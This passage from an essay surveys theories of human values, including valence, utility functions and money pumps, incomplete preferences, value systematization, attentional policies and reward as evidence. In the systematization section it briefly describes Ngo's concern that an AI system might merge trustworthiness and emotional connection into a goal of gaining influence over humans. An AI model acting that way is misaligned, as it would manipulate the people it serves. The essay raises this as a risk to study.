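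Byrnes agrees that she can think longer and change her mind, but he holds that thinking longer only means having more thoughts, each with its own immediate valence. On his view, reflection works through the same signals and can't overrule them from outside. This makes it hard to say which of the two valences shows what she values, even if only one survives reflection. Byrnes himself ties the word "values" more closely to how people think about their own desires.

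### Exceptions to additivity

The claim that a thought's valence is a weighted average of the valences of its parts has obvious counterexamples. People who hate traffic like the thought of avoiding it, and people enjoy the thought of defeating an enemy more the more they hate him. Each thought includes something the person dislikes, which should lower the average.

In his response to these cases, which he rewrote in June 2026, Byrnes distinguishes actual valence from a "valence guess", an estimate of upcoming valence that the brain learns from experience, much as a reinforcement learner learns to forecast reward. Only the guess is supposed to be roughly additive. In many situations the brain adopts the guess, and then actual valence is additive too. But innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry, are the ultimate source of valence, and they can override the guess and make something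 definitely good or bad. Byrnes thinks this kind of override explains the pleasure of imagining an enemy's defeat. His explanation for traffic is simpler: someone who thinks about avoiding it is probably picturing clear roads, which she likes.

The revision keeps additivity but limits its scope. An override could explain almost any exception, so the claim doesn't predict much about actual valence until someone can specify in advance when the drives will intervene. Byrnes acknowledges that this requires studying how each drive works and that he is unsure of some details. He still feels strongly that the guess is roughly linear, because of brain anatomy and learning algorithms. A reader of the series suggested that the brain might instead learn a more complicated way of combining the parts. The gym example holds either way, because it only requires that valence change with attention.

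### Why valence and not salience

Although attention can reverse someone's view of the gym, Carruthers, Worley and Byrnes all build their accounts on valence rather than on salience in the ordinary, unsigned sense. Carruthers treats valence as one of the things that make something salient. A proofreader who reads the word "island" may start thinking about a Caribbean holiday because her memories of it are pleasant enough to capture her attention. An accident captures her attention because it is horrible. She would pay to go back to the island and to avoid the accident, and salience alone can't explain the difference. In Byrnes's model, attention determines how much each part of a thought counts, and the part's valence determines whether it counts for or against the plan.

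### Is this the wrong level of description?

Worley later made the more radical claim that preferences come after decisions and don't produce them. In his account, a brain process that he thinks runs largely on valence generates each decision, and preferences are statistical regularities in those decisions. If a man orders tea on nine mornings out of ten, his preference for tea is that pattern. Worley notes that animals make decisions whether or not they are aware of having preferences. He allows one exception, when people notice their own patterns and take them into account in later choices. In this version of his view, values are the inputs to the decision process, and his best guess is that those inputs are valence.

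One critic grants that the brain plausibly computes a single currency and uses it to rate most decisions, but denies that this currency is what anyone means by values. Moving electric charge is the reason a computer plays a video game, but the moving charge and the game are the same events at two levels of description, so neither happens before the other. The critic thinks preferences relate to the brain's decision process in the same way, so they come neither before nor after its decisions. An AI system meant to learn what people value should learn about the higher level, where preferences are.

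Worley concedes much of this. He says he may have claimed too much about preferences coming after decisions, and that neuroscience is only part of the problem. But he thinks the higher level isn't enough on its own, because any description of people's preferences is an approximation. A very capable AI that optimised for the approximation would drift towards cases where the approximation is wrong, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Worley hopes a model of the process behind the preferences would leave less room for such errors. A second critic doubts that this process is easier to model than its results, since people are easier to predict by studying them than by studying the evolution that produced them. Worley agrees that the process is harder to model, but replies that evidence about the brain could reveal preferences that a person's behaviour hasn't yet shown.

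I think the objection succeeds against the claim that values are valence signals, but not against the claim that values are built from them, which is all Byrnes's comparison with atoms and bacteria needs. The second claim still leaves open which patterns in a person's valences count as her values. The woman at the gym likes her resolution and dislikes the place where she has to keep it, and both patterns are equally real facts about her brain.

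## The view that values are, or should be, a coherent utility function

People who model values as a utility function don't think the woman at the gym refutes their view. Some think she has a fixed utility for going, and that her changeable choices are a poor measure of it. Others accept that she may have no utility function but think she ought to have one, because people whose preferences conflict can end up paying for nothing. A third group expects her values to become more systematic as she reflects on them.

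### Choices as noisy readings

Suppose a man orders tea on nine mornings out of ten and coffee on the tenth. On the descriptive version of the view, he prefers tea every morning, and choosing coffee was an error. In a common statistical model of such errors, the odds that he picks one drink over another depend only on the gap between their utilities. His odds of picking tea over coffee are 9 to 1. If his odds of picking coffee over water are also 9 to 1, his odds of picking tea over water should be 81 to 1, or about 99 mornings in a hundred. If he picks tea over water on only 70, no set of utilities with this kind of noise fits his choices.

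The descriptive view is testable, but this version works only if the errors are random. On Byrnes's account, the gym-goer wavers because her attention shifts, and a gym that keeps texting her about her resolution could push her choices in one direction for months. An observer who averaged those choices would partly be measuring the effect of the texts.

One proposal from the alignment literature traces the errors to particular parts of the brain. It starts from a neuroscientific theory that three systems assign values to options. The model-based system predicts where each action would lead and searches for the best result. The model-free system stores only how well an action has gone before. If a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese and someone poisons the cheese, this system still favours the lever because it has no record of what the lever delivers. The Pavlovian system produces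 built-in reactions, such as approaching food. Animals approach food even when an experimenter has made it recede as they approach and come closer as they retreat.

If all three systems influence choice, a person's behaviour could break the axioms even though one of the systems follows a utility function. On reflection she might disown the stored habits and built-in reactions, and endorse only what the model-based system values. Those valuations would be her hidden utility function. The proposal was tentative, because nobody knew how the systems combine or whether the model-based one uses a coherent utility function.

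Critics replied that natural selection acted only on the combined output of the systems, so there is no reason to trust any one of them alone. Love and friendship might depend on the two systems she disowned, and people seem to get much of their fun from things they didn't plan. Some also doubt that the brain divides so neatly. But even if the neuroscience is right, it can't settle which system's valuations are hers. She has to judge that herself, presumably using all three systems.

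An easier way to give everyone a utility function is to assign 1 to whatever a person actually does and 0 to everything else. Every deterministic creature or machine maximises a function of this kind, whatever it does, so saying that a person maximises one doesn't help predict their behaviour.

We can also ask someone to choose when there is nothing to measure. In *A short dialogue on comparability of values*, one speaker argues that we can find out whether someone values a candlelit dinner more than a sunset walk by asking her to choose. The other speaker imagines a person with two buttons, one for "one mile is heavier than one hour" and the other for the reverse. She can press one, but that wouldn't show that miles have a weight. A commenter replies that people's actions do imply preferences, though very noisily, to the extent that the actions are consistent. This is fair, but it makes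 the descriptive view depend on how consistent people are.

### Three dollars for nothing

The normative version doesn't depend on how people actually choose. The car buyer who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A owns car A and has $100. A dealer offers her three swaps at $1 each.

| | Car | Money |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A | $100 |
| After swapping A for C | C | $99 |
| After swapping C for B | B | $98 |
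| After swapping B for A | A | $97 |

Each time, she preferred what she got by more than the dollar she paid. She now has her old car and $3 less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a similar money pump and warns that the simple argument has a serious flaw. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) explains how foresight blocks the pump. If the buyer knows about all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $97. She prefers C and $99, so she stops after the first swap. She has paid $1 for a car she prefers to A, and nobody has exploited her.

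Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence. The dealer first offers to go away for $1. If she refuses, he offers her B for A, and if she refuses that too, he offers her C for A. She knows that she would accept C at the last step, so at the second step she would be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first step, then, she is choosing between A with $1 less and B, and she pays the dollar. She could have kept both A and the dollar by refusing all three offers. A longer version costs her more than $1,000,000.

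This argument assumes that she would pay at least a little for anything she prefers, and that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. It also assumes that only the options still open should guide a choice, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. He doesn't assume that such dealers are common, because he thinks someone's rationality can't depend on the situations she happens to face.

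Other philosophers give these arguments less weight. Wlodek Rabinowicz holds in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) that they don't establish that the constraints are inherently rational. Isaac Levi rejects every such argument that involves a series of choices. Still, it is hard to see what a person gains from a cycle of strict preferences, and money pumps support the ban on such cycles better than they support any other requirement in this debate.

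The ban is weaker than the transitivity axiom, however. As Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, the classic pump doesn't cover other failures of transitivity. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she prefers three lumps to one. She has no cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson creates one by offering her gambles on the roll of a die:

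| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Second gamble | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |
| Third gamble | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |

If she compares the first gamble with the second column by column, she is indifferent in the first two columns and prefers the first gamble in the third, so it seems that she should prefer the first gamble overall. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. These preferences form a cycle, which the dealer can exploit. But each gamble gives her a one-in-three chance of each cup, so she could reasonably be indifferent between all three and reject the column-by-column rule. The case for full transitivity is only as strong as that rule, or the similar assumptions Gustafsson uses in its place, and his argument also assumes completeness.

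### Paying to avoid a later choice

An argument for independence has to involve chance as well as trades. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a coin flip for $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way. Each preference seems sensible, but together they violate independence. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that u($1 million) is more than half of u($3 million), and the second implies that it is less than half.

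A stranger can exploit her if she holds a two-stage lottery ticket. She has a two-in-three chance of getting through the first stage, and the second stage is a coin flip for $3 million, so her overall chance of winning is one in three. The stranger offers to go away for $100. If she refuses and gets through the first stage, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin flip.

She knows that she would take the million at that point, so refusing to pay gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She would rather keep her ticket and have $100 less, so she pays. Yet she could have refused both offers and kept the ticket for free.

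A person who satisfies independence is safe from this sort of loss. *Money pumping* explains that when she trades a lottery for one she prefers, at least one possible result of the draw leaves her better off than she would have been. So no series of trades she accepts can be certain to leave her where she started but with less money.

This pump has the same premises as Gustafsson's argument against cycles, and completeness isn't one of them. The full independence axiom is stronger, and to derive it Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity and a principle about improving the prizes in a lottery. Separability is more questionable here than it was with the cars, because the ticket holder cares about how the risks of the whole plan fit together, and separability requires her to ignore any risk she has already survived.

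### Buchak's alternative

Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which the ticket holder can be rational. In expected utility theory, a cautious person's caution has to come from her utilities, for example because a second million adds less than the first. Buchak adds a third ingredient, a function r that describes how much a person lets a given chance of doing better count. For a gamble with two possible results, the risk-weighted value is

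u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the chance of the better result. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has an r that is lower than p, so the worse result counts for more.

For the ticket holder, let u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1, u($3 million) = 2.8 and r(p) = p/(2 − p). These numbers are invented, but they reproduce both of her preferences.

| | Chance of winning | Weight r(p) | Risk-weighted value |
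|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flip for $3 million | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.93 |
| One-in-three chance of $3 million | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.56 |
| Two-in-three chance of $1 million | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

She has a stable utility for each prize and a stable attitude to risk, so her choices are not erratic. But no set of utilities alone accounts for them, so she has no VNM utility function.

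The stranger can still take her $100 if she predicts that she will accept the million. One way to avoid this is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. She decides at the outset to keep the ticket, and if she gets through the first stage, she turns the million down.

Gustafsson rejects this. If she still prefers the million when it is offered, she acts against her own preference. If making the plan changes her preference, she escaped only by giving up the preferences that were being criticized. She might instead say that she cares about keeping to her plans, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, since her reasons for making the plan no longer apply. He acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on what people may rationally prefer. The restriction is hard to reconcile with one attraction of VNM utility, that outcomes can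 include anything a person cares about, because many people care about being someone who finishes what they decided to do.

The money pump gives people a good reason to obey independence if they already think each choice should depend only on what is still possible. Someone who evaluates whole plans has a reason to reject that premise, and can do so without accepting cyclic preferences.

### The egg and the album

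Completeness is the most debated axiom in AI safety, where writers often cite "coherence theorems" to argue that an advanced AI system will either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative by the system's own preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reviewed these theorems and concluded that none shows this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments would support the claim if their assumptions held, but they aren't theorems, because those assumptions might be false.

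Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make her choose it. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. The test isn't conclusive, because a person could be indifferent between the album and the egg both with and without the dollar, as the coffee drinker is between neighbouring cups, and then she would violate transitivity instead. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions of rationality under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness.

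A person with a gap could lose money. If she owns the egg, she might swap it for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. She might then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. Thornley answers that she can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one she previously turned down. Under this policy, she keeps the album after giving up the egg, which her preferences allow. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming, she can follow the policy without ever acting against a preference.

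Gustafsson has a pump that is meant to force her to pay. The egg's owner hears four offers in turn:

1. The dealer will go away for $1.
2. He will go away for $2.
3. He will swap the album for the egg.
4. He will swap the album for the egg, but she must add $1.

She may permissibly accept the fourth offer, which would leave her with the album minus a dollar. She could have had the album for free one step earlier, so Gustafsson argues that she should accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, she would then be choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and she might permissibly pay. To guard against that, she should pay $1 at the start.

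But she could refuse all four offers and keep the egg without ever passing up something she prefers. The precautions make sense only if she can't count on herself to refuse. Gustafsson replies that accepting the fourth offer would not be irrational once she reached it. Even if he is right, Thornley needs only the weaker claim that an agent can follow the policy without acting against its preferences. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers formal theorems for the same conclusion, in response to John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that preferential gaps lead agents into dominated strategies.

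The economist Peter Hammond does have a theorem that yields completeness, along with transitivity and independence. It assumes that a person's behaviour in every possible decision tree should make sense as avoiding regrettable consequences. How much this proves depends on what counts as regrettable. The woman who ends up with the album has nothing to regret by her own preferences, since she doesn't prefer the egg.

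Even so, incomplete preferences cause a problem. Suppose a woman has two job offers. The one abroad is 3 points better for her career than her present job and 1 point worse for her family life, and the one near her parents is the reverse. She prefers an option only if it is better in both respects, so she prefers neither offer to her present job. But a coin flip between the offers averages 1 point better in both respects. If she ranks gambles by these averages, which satisfies independence, she must prefer the coin flip to her present job, though she knows it will give her a job she doesn't prefer to her own. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves a general version of this conflict. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, independence is incompatible with the principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must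 prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second.

This is a more serious problem for incomplete preferences than the money pumps, but it doesn't show that people should fill the gaps, because they could give up independence instead. Completeness remains the axiom that money pumps support least. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume it. That is true of the full-strength axioms, but the arguments against cycles and against the ticket holder's pair of preferences work without it. Those two arguments aren't enough to give anyone a VNM utility function.

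Continuity doesn't even have a true money-pump argument to support it. Gustafsson points out that someone who accepts no risk of death for a small gain would pay some fixed amount to remove even the tiniest such risk. Whoever took her money would have to give her something in return, though almost nothing, and Gustafsson himself describes this as only almost a money-pump argument.

### Becoming more systematic

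The developmental version doesn't require people to have a utility function now. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a process in which people come to see their existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Someone who is bothered by a felled forest, a polluted river and a dead whale may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. A child who loves winning games may grow into an adult who wants large-scale achievements. Ngo compares this with physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

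Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with moral intuitions similar to other people's, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This goal covers many of those intuitions and gives answers where they were vague, but it also has implications that most people find unacceptable. Ngo explains this as a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the wish to preserve one's existing values and goals. He argues that utilitarianism mainly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

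Ngo thinks the drive to systematise is strongest in morality and weak elsewhere, and notes that people rarely feel any urge to systematise their taste in food. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. For example, someone who cares about friendship in general may gradually come to care mainly about a few particular friends.

A person can also have systematic values without having a VNM utility function. A man might reduce his whole morality to the rule that he must never lie. His values would be simple and broad, but if he refused to accept even a tiny chance of lying for any benefit, he would violate continuity. A utilitarian who weighed risks in Buchak's way would violate independence.

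Ngo is mainly concerned that AI systems might systematise their values in ways people would not want. A system that values both appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections with its users might come to treat both as ways of gaining influence over humans. Valuing influence is simpler and accounts for much of the system's earlier behaviour, but nobody would say the system had valued influence all along. Likewise, two people could start with identical values and end with different ones because one cared more about simplicity, and neither result would show what they valued at the start.

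## The view that values are learned concepts, habits of attention or considered judgements

Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* describes a man who is addicted to cigarettes and wants to quit. When he imagines how a cigarette would taste and feel, the thought appeals to him and he lights up. He has also noticed that these urges keep him from quitting, so he dislikes having them. It is hard to read his values directly from his signals or his choices. His signals favour smoking at some moments and quitting at others. He mostly chooses to smoke, but he would be annoyed to hear that he values smoking. Several writers therefore identify values with something that people learn or work out from their signals.

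### Concepts that carry feelings

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Kaj Sotala proposes that values are concepts. Like Carruthers, he starts from rewards that natural selection built in, such as food. To collect these rewards, an animal must learn which situations lead to them, and this is easier if it treats similar situations alike. If four places are each one step away from a meal, Sotala expects the animal to form a single concept for all four.

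An AI system that DeepMind trained to play Atari games developed something similar. In Space Invaders, it gave similar internal representations to some screens that looked different but had about the same expected future score. It also separated screens that looked alike but differed in that score. This shows that a reward learner can form such concepts, though it is only weak evidence that brains do.

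Sotala then suggests that the brain stores its value function, at least partly, in the pleasant or unpleasant feelings that accompany concepts. These feelings change with circumstances, as a value function should. Someone walking alone at night may start to see streets as safe or dangerous, and dread a route she enjoys by day. The feelings also spread from an outcome to whatever leads to it. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion where he might be invited to one. A reinforcement learner similarly passes the value of a state back to earlier states.

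On this account, a value is a concept that someone cares about for its own sake because it covers situations that have rewarded them before. A man who took up running to lose weight may still love it after he stops caring about his weight. If he would have quit then, running was only a means to losing weight.

Concepts also last longer than signals. The woman who goes weeks without thinking about her promise to a dead friend has no evaluative signal about it during that time, but she still has the concept, and the feeling comes back when she thinks of the promise. However, the definition seems to include too much. The man who fears snakes has a strong negative feeling about zoos, but he would probably call that feeling a problem he wants to get rid of rather than one of his values.

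### Testing an objection to utility functions

Sotala has four objections to modelling values as a utility function besides violations of the axioms, which he doesn't think are the most serious problem. A utility function can't easily represent inner conflict, as when an addict desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. It leaves out experience, so it doesn't distinguish things that people want and enjoy from things they only want. It doesn't explain how values change. It also doesn't help people apply their old values to new situations.

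His example of a new situation is the aeroplane. American law traditionally gave landowners control of all the airspace above their land, which would have let them sue every airline that flew over. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The decision presumably seemed sensible because it did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. But someone who knew that people preferred unlimited ownership, but not why, couldn't have worked that out.

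The objection about inner conflict is only partly right. The outcomes in a VNM utility function can include a person's own desires, so the smoker could have these utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| No craving, doesn't smoke | 1 |
| Craving, smokes | 0.4 |
| Craving, doesn't smoke | 0.2 |

He smokes whenever he has a craving, because smoking then has a utility of 0.4 and abstaining has a utility of 0.2. He would also welcome a treatment with a 50% chance of ending his cravings, since its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. His preferences satisfy all four axioms even though he wants to smoke and wishes he didn't want to.

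But this man isn't in conflict about what to do once the craving arrives. Sotala's other example is harder for the utility model to explain. In the Less Is More task, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their utilities from their pointing would conclude that they prefer two treats to five. Sotala thinks it safe to assume that the children were unhappy with the result, though the researchers didn't report their reactions.

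A defender of utility functions can reply that the children prefer five treats and point at the wrong tray by mistake. The defender would need evidence of that preference other than their pointing, because random errors wouldn't lead a child to the wrong tray most of the time.

Sotala's own account can represent the smoker's wish to quit as a good feeling about quitting, but he admits that it, too, doesn't fully explain why people act against such wishes. He suggests adding separate mental systems for short-term and long-term rewards. So inner conflict is a good reason not to infer values from choices alone, but it doesn't show that values are concepts. Sotala also says that his framework isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it would not have predicted the known result that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements about moral dilemmas.

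### Values learned from language

Any rewarding experience could produce one of Sotala's concepts. In a more specific account from the alignment literature, values are mainly linguistic concepts that people absorb from their culture. Its author calls it speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong.

On this account, much of the brain learns by predicting what it will see and hear, including what other people will say. People often talk about what is fair, loyal or selfish, so a child who learns to predict their speech will acquire these concepts, much as a language model does. At this stage she understands fairness but may not care about it. She comes to care because adults praise her for being fair and because she often hears "fair" used with words like "good" and "right", which already have positive valence for her.

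These concepts guide behaviour most when more basic rewards give little direction. A hungry person looks for food, but a well-fed person with a free afternoon asks what she should do, and her idea of "should" comes largely from the people around her. The smoker's two sides would come from different kinds of learning, so they need not agree. Nicotine trained his habit, while his doctor, his family and years of public health campaigns taught him to think of quitting as good.

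The account also implies that valence spreads between concepts that often occur together. If a woman supports one policy and keeps hearing her political allies endorse a second one alongside it, she may come to like the second without examining it. This could explain why people's opinions on unrelated issues are often correlated. But she might also adopt the second policy because she trusts her allies' judgement, which wouldn't require valence to spread.

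One critic objects that drives such as the desire for status persist even when people are well fed, so culture can shape values less than the account implies. He also worries that the values people put into words are simply the ones that spread well from person to person, so an AI system that learned values from language might serve social norms better than it served people. The author replies that the drive for status works through culture, because people gain status by living up to whatever their community admires. That would explain why values differ so much between communities, but it also means that an innate drive supplies much of the motivation.

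Another critic doubts that words matter so much. A gardener can love spring without having any feelings about metal springs, so the valence attaches to the concept rather than the word. People can also care deeply about things they struggle to put into words. Both points favour Sotala's broader claim that values are concepts, whether or not people learned them through language.

### Policies of attention

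Both accounts rely on the brain's estimates of reward. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that identifying values with the expected value of actions, or with the intrinsic reward of outcomes, is incomplete. Joe Edelman's *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021) looks for values in what people pay attention to before they have options to compare.

Edelman gives the example of saying something witty to his colleagues. He had already decided to look for witty things to say, and without that decision the jokes wouldn't have been among his options. He calls this kind of standing decision an attentional policy, and thinks it reveals more about him than his choice of that remark over his second-best joke or over saying nothing. A colleague looking for chances to encourage people would have had different options in the same conversation.

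Von Neumann and Morgenstern's chooser, by contrast, starts with a given set of options. In a talk abstract, *CLLAM Seminar* (2024), the philosopher Sebastian Watzl points out that standard decision theory has no role for attention, even though attention is essential to how people act and revise their beliefs.

Attentional policies are more specific than words such as "honesty". One honest person might notice how she feels about each subject that comes up and let it show, while another watches for false impressions her listener may be forming and corrects them. Policies also compete for attention, because nobody can look for everything at once. A man who spends dinner looking for jokes has less attention left for how his sister is feeling. Edelman therefore considers attentional policies better evidence of priorities than a wish to be witty, kind and precise at the same time.

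Edelman doesn't count every attentional policy as a value. A driver watches the road because she doesn't want to crash, and an employee chooses his words carefully because his boss fires people who speak imprecisely. Both adopted their policies for the payoff. Edelman's contrasting example is someone who decides to be more honest with friends. After she tells a friend about a struggle, the friendship feels closer, she finds it easier to think of what to say, and the friend is unexpectedly helpful. She takes these benefits as evidence that honesty is part of what makes a friendship good, rather than as the payoff of honesty. Edelman calls this a constitutive judgement and proposes that a person's values are the attentional policies she adopts because of such judgements.

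To tell the two kinds of policy apart, he would ask a person several questions:

- Why is the policy wise? The driver has one reason, staying alive. The honest friend gives scattered reasons and suspects that there are more to discover.
- What if the payoff no longer depended on the policy? If the driver learned that she would crash whatever she did, she might as well look at the scenery. If the friend could magically get the same closeness and help without opening up, would she stop being honest?
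- Would she let a clone do it for her? The driver would be glad to. The friend would want to have her own conversations.
- What else is she keeping an eye on? The employee watches for signs that his job is safe, while the friend gives her whole attention to being honest.

Edelman reports that the answers almost always agree, though he gives no data. The second question is especially useful for the smoker, because two men could make the same choices and say the same things about quitting, yet answer it differently. Suppose someone invented a harmless cigarette. If the smoker had been resisting cigarettes only to protect his lungs, he could stop resisting and lose nothing he cared about. But if he had been trying to become someone whom cravings don't control, he would still want to quit.

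The test gives a stranger result for Janet, another of Edelman's examples, who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. Edelman would look at how she searched. If she considered many ways of taking responsibility for her family, the job expresses her values. If she was desperate for any job that would feed them, her choice mostly reflects a bad situation and isn't proof that she likes the job. That conclusion is sensible, but the same test implies that feeding her children isn't one of her values, because she would be delighted if someone else paid for their food.

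Hardly anyone would agree that Janet doesn't value her children being fed. The test picks out activities that people want to take part in themselves but misses outcomes that they want no matter who brings them about. Edelman partly accepts this, since his definition excludes political causes and visions of how society should be. But many people would list such causes among the things they care about most.

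### When salience deserves to be followed

People adopt attentional policies, but some things, such as a car alarm, get their attention whether they like it or not. Watzl nevertheless argues in *The Rationality of Salience* that people are rationally entitled to pay more attention to whatever they feel their attention drawn to, unless they have reasons not to or something has distorted what they find salient.

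One of Watzl's arguments is that nobody could manage without relying on salience. If a person needed a good reason before attending to anything, she would have to find and weigh the possible reasons. But weighing a reason requires attending to it, which would require another reason, so she would never get started. Something automatic therefore has to set her attention by default. Watzl argues that she is entitled to rely on it, and not merely excused for doing so, because otherwise no one would ever be entitled to act.

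He also argues that the automatic system usually works well. Things tend to stand out when they are surprising, relevant to what someone is doing, or similar to things that were rewarding to notice before. Salient objects often distract people from their task in laboratory studies because the experimenters designed them to. Outside the laboratory, it is useful to be distracted by a crying child or a bear in the forest.

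The entitlement covers only attention. It doesn't make it rational to prefer the most salient option or to click on the most salient item in a social media feed. If the smoker sees a packet of cigarettes on a friend's table, his past rewards will make it stand out, and glancing at it isn't irrational. But his decision to quit is a reason to look away, and the pull on his attention is no reason to take a cigarette.

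But policies and salience can influence each other. According to Watzl, people can't change what they find salient at will, but it depends partly on their current task and changes slowly with practice. A woman who has spent years looking for false impressions in conversation may find that she now notices them without trying. An observer who tracked only what caught her attention couldn't tell whether she had once chosen to look for them or had simply grown up with a suspicious father. Edelman's questions might help, because they are about what she would want to keep doing.

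### Reward as evidence about values

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell distinguish learning from learning about something. A rat that presses a lever more often after getting food has learned, in the sense that its behaviour has adapted. A scientist learns about planets by revising her picture of them to fit the evidence. Wentworth and Lorell hold that people treat their own values as something to learn about, as the scientist does with planets, and that reward signals are the evidence.

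Their example is a woman who thinks about eating escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, and feels disgusted. Her disgust might be a sign that escamoles are bad by her own values. But she also knows that she has a built-in aversion to putting insects in her mouth, which would produce the same disgust whatever her values were. So her disgust is only weak evidence about her values. In the same way, wet pavement is much weaker evidence of rain if you know that the sprinkler was on.

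Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that escamoles are bad by her own values and, independently, 20% confident that she has the built-in aversion. Either one would be certain to cause disgust, and nothing else would. The probability that she feels disgust is

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

so when she does feel it, her confidence that escamoles are bad by her values rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. If she then learns that she definitely has the aversion, her confidence goes back to 50%, because she would have felt disgust in any case. She hasn't found out that she likes escamoles, but she no longer has a reason to think she doesn't. The smoker can reason similarly. If nicotine is enough to explain his cravings, they are not evidence that he values smoking.

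This reasoning treats her values as one possible cause of her disgust, which raises the question of what values are. A follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, describes them as fictional in the way Harry Potter is. People can learn about him and have beliefs about him, but they can see him only through a page or a screen. People see their values through reward signals in the same way. In a related analogy, a television shows an apple and half the picture suddenly turns blue. Viewers conclude that the television is faulty, not that the apple has changed.

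One critic replies that without a real apple, nothing determines whether the blue is a fault or part of the picture. Suppose a man who loves singing finds it meaningless while he is ill. He could say that the illness is distorting his rewards, or that he values singing only when he is healthy. Both descriptions fit everything he has felt. People disagree in the same way about whether they would enter a machine that gave them wonderful but unreal experiences, and each side can accuse the other of misreading its rewards.

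The escamoles example makes this problem easy to miss, because an inborn disgust at insects seems separate from a person's values. But the dislike of pain is inborn too, and most people would count avoiding pain among the things they care about. A person can't use the method until she has decided which causes of her rewards belong to her values, and she can't work that out from the rewards alone.

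A second critic denies that people discover their values at all. When a teenager abandons what he once thought was the highest aim in life, in this critic's view his values have changed, just as grape juice changes into wine and wasn't wine all along. Wentworth and Lorell's claim can still be true, because it concerns how the brain treats values, and a brain could gather evidence about its values even if there were no fixed values to find. But then their account describes how people think about their values without showing that there is anything for them to be right or wrong about.

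### What people sincerely say

Byrnes has a much simpler definition. To find out what someone's values are, he would ask them and write down the answer, except in rare cases, such as when they are trolling him. He suspects that the question is mostly about how to use the word "values", and he likes this definition because it matches how people around him use it.

It also allows a person's values to differ from the valence that drives his actions, even though Byrnes thinks that valence underlies both what people say and what they do. When the smoker says "I'm going to quit", the thought of saying it has to appeal to him. That thought is attractive because it includes how he will look to his listener and to himself, while the effort of quitting is vague and far off. When he reaches for a cigarette an hour later, the taste gets most of his attention. He can be sincere when he speaks and still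 smoke, because he is responding to two different thoughts.

Byrnes doesn't take every statement about what people value at face value. Many people who say they value being a good friend are bad friends. If they mean what they say, he expects them to feel bad about this, deny it, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If they do none of these things, he concludes that they were lying or confused. Avoidance makes this test hard to apply, because someone who avoids a question can behave much like someone who has no interest in it.

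On each of these accounts, the smoker could value quitting even if he smokes every day. They differ in what would show that he doesn't:

| If his values are | He doesn't value quitting if |
|---|---|
| Concepts that carry feelings | the thought of being a non-smoker leaves him cold |
| Attentional policies adopted for their own sake | he would happily stop resisting once cigarettes were harmless |
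| What his rewards are evidence about | something else, such as fear of his wife's anger, fully explains why quitting appeals to him |
| What he sincerely professes | he says he wants to quit, but smokes without guilt, denial, excuses or avoidance |

A man who wants to quit only to protect his lungs would therefore value quitting by Byrnes's definition but not by Edelman's. Both could be right about the man's psychology, because they use the word "values" for different parts of it.

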